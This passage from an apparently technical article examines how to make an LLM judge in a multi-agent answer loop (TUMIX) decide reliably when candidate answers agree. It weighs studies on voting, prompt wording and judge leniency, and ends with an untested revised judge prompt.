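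To check the judges, two people labelled 400 conversations, deciding only whether the model's final answer meant the same as the reference. They agreed on 97.5% of the conversations and settled the rest by discussion. The majority verdict of the eleven judges matched their labels on 96.0%, and the best single judge matched on 92.5%. Individual judges' average acceptance rates ranged from about 40% to 72%, and majority voting cancelled much of this variation in leniency.

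The result suggests that models can largely ignore wording when a prompt tells them to. It doesn't show that a narrow question works better than a broad one, because Teja and colleagues didn't test a broad one. The judges also had a wider task than the labellers, because they had to list every answer the model had proposed and find the first correct one.

A convergence judge has a harder task because it has no reference answer and may have to compare 15 long explanations with one another. A program could bring the task closer to Teja and colleagues' by having the judge compare each other candidate with the most common answer, which takes 14 comparisons instead of 105. Even then, if the judge wrongly reported a difference in 4% of comparisons between matching answers, and its errors were independent, a set of 15 matching answers would pass all 14 comparisons only 56% of the time. This method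 would therefore work best with a rule that requires most candidates to match, not all.

### Asking more than once

A designer can also ask the same judge several times and take a majority vote. In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition with Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a judge to decide whether a computer's transcript of speech meant the same as the correct one. They compared its verdicts on 120 transcripts with the average verdict of 30 people. A single vote correlated at 0.8543 with the human average, and a majority of three raised this to 0.8628. Five or seven votes did no better than three overall.

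The gain from three votes is small enough to be due to chance, because the correlation typically varied by 0.025 to 0.029 between runs on the test's three datasets.

Each of these votes consisted of two calls, with the transcripts in opposite orders, and counted as "same meaning" only if both calls returned that verdict. This guards against bias toward whichever text comes first, but it also makes the judge stricter. If each call independently has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting a difference, both calls pass a matching pair only 81% of the time, and a majority of three such votes still rejects it about 9.5% of the time. The six calls therefore barely reduce false continues, but they cut a 10% rate of false stops to about 0.03%.

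Taking the majority of three calls, with the candidates in a different order each time, would help with a judge that continues too often only if its errors are occasional and random. It would lower a false-continue rate of 10% to 2.8%. Voting strengthens whichever tendency the judge already has, so if the judge wrongly continues 80% of the time, the majority would do so about 90% of the time. A judge that objects to wording because its prompt tells it to would probably raise the same objection on every call.

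A round with fifteen agents and one $0.14 judge call costs $2.54. Two more judge calls raise the cost to $2.82. A panel of eleven judges, as in Teja and colleagues' experiment, would raise it to $3.94 at the same price per call.

### Rewording the prompt

The evidence on rewording the judge's prompt is mixed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) tried to bring a model's ratings of code quality closer to reference ratings by changing its prompt over several rounds. The model rated 54 software repositories from 1 to 5.

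| Round | Change to the prompt | Ratings that matched exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (baseline) | 46.30% (25 of 54) |
| 2 | Tighter definitions of each score, to reduce leniency | 44.44% (24) |
| 3 | A limit on the score for server code with memory leaks | 46.30% (25) |
| 4 | Instructions to verify the rating step by step | 44.44% (24) |
| 5 | A limit on the score for a similar fault in user-interface code | 42.59% (23) |
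| 6 | The reasons must come before the score | 51.85% (28) |

Four rounds of rubric changes brought no progress, while changing the output order gained five repositories over round 5. Wahi concludes that a model may not follow advice in a rubric but can't avoid a fixed output order.

The sample is too small to settle this. With 54 repositories, each percentage has a margin of error of about 13 points, and Wahi ran each version once. Engineers rated only 15 of the repositories, and a model calibrated on their ratings rated the rest.

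The successful change also offers little to TUMIX, which already prompts its judge to reason before giving a verdict. Reasoning first doesn't necessarily make a judge more lenient, either, since the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were stricter when they wrote their critique first.

Other experiments show that wording can greatly change a judge's strictness. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had four small models decide whether AI agents' actions complied with a written safety policy. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one, for example from "any violation" to "clear and significant violations", changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that detailed prompts lowered the share of errors that were wrongful acceptances by 28.9 percentage points, with little effect on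 accuracy.

These findings may be compatible with Wahi's. The policies in Weng and colleagues' experiment defined what counted as a violation, so changing the definition changed the right verdict. Wahi's rubric changes were meant to make the model give proper weight to faults it had excused, which is a matter of judgment. The TUMIX prompt is more like the safety policies because it defines which differences justify another round, so narrowing that definition should reduce false continues, although nobody seems to have tested this on a convergence judge.

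Rewording a judge's prompt can also change its verdicts unintentionally. Weng and colleagues also rewrote the policies without changing their meaning, as three annotators confirmed, and ran the original prompt several times to measure how often verdicts changed by chance. The share of changed verdicts was up to 9.1 percentage points higher with the rewritten policies than with repeated runs of the original. Even a cosmetic edit to a judge's prompt is therefore a reason to repeat the audit.

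Zhang and colleagues test wording more cleanly by adding one strict or permissive instruction about evidence and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. A designer could apply this to the TUMIX prompt by removing only the sentence that tells the judge to continue over differences in phrasing or emphasis. If the judge still continued when it should have stopped, the cause would have to be the rest of the prompt or the model.

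The designer should set some labelled questions aside until the prompt is final. One version of Wahi's prompt matched 80% of the ratings on the 15 repositories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on all 54. If no wording works, the designer can instead account for the judge's strictness by fitting Morandi's score distributions to its scores.

### A prompt for material differences

The following prompt is an untested illustration of how a designer might revise the one in TUMIX.

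> Decide whether the candidate answers below agree in substance.
>
> Two answers differ in substance if they would lead a reader to a different conclusion, make the conclusion depend on different conditions, or express clearly different confidence in it. A difference in emphasis counts only if it has one of these effects. Ignore all other differences in wording, order, length and detail. Ignore differences in reasoning unless the question asks for reasons.
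>
> First state each answer's conclusion, conditions and confidence in one sentence. Then quote the passages that show any difference in substance, or write "none".
>
> End with CONTINUE if you quoted a difference, or STOP if you did not.

The question and the candidates would follow. The prompt leaves out the instruction to err on the side of caution and the note that discourages stopping before round 3. It also requires the judge to describe what a reader would learn from each answer before looking for differences. The quotations make the verdict easier to check because a program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the candidates. For a similar reason, Teja and colleagues required their judges to copy out the words that gave the correct answer.

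A judge that followed this prompt would stop after the three explanations of why 13 is the next prime. It would also stop after the first three answers about the tyre-pressure light, in which the first step is always to check the tyres.

The main risk is a false stop. This prompt ends the loop unless the judge can point to a material difference, whereas the TUMIX prompt continues it when the judge is in doubt. For example, the fourth tyre answer calls the warning "usually nothing to worry about", but a one-sentence summary might reduce it to "cold or a puncture, and checking would tell you", which sounds much like the others. The judge would then stop the loop even though the fourth answer gives the driver a reason to skip the check.
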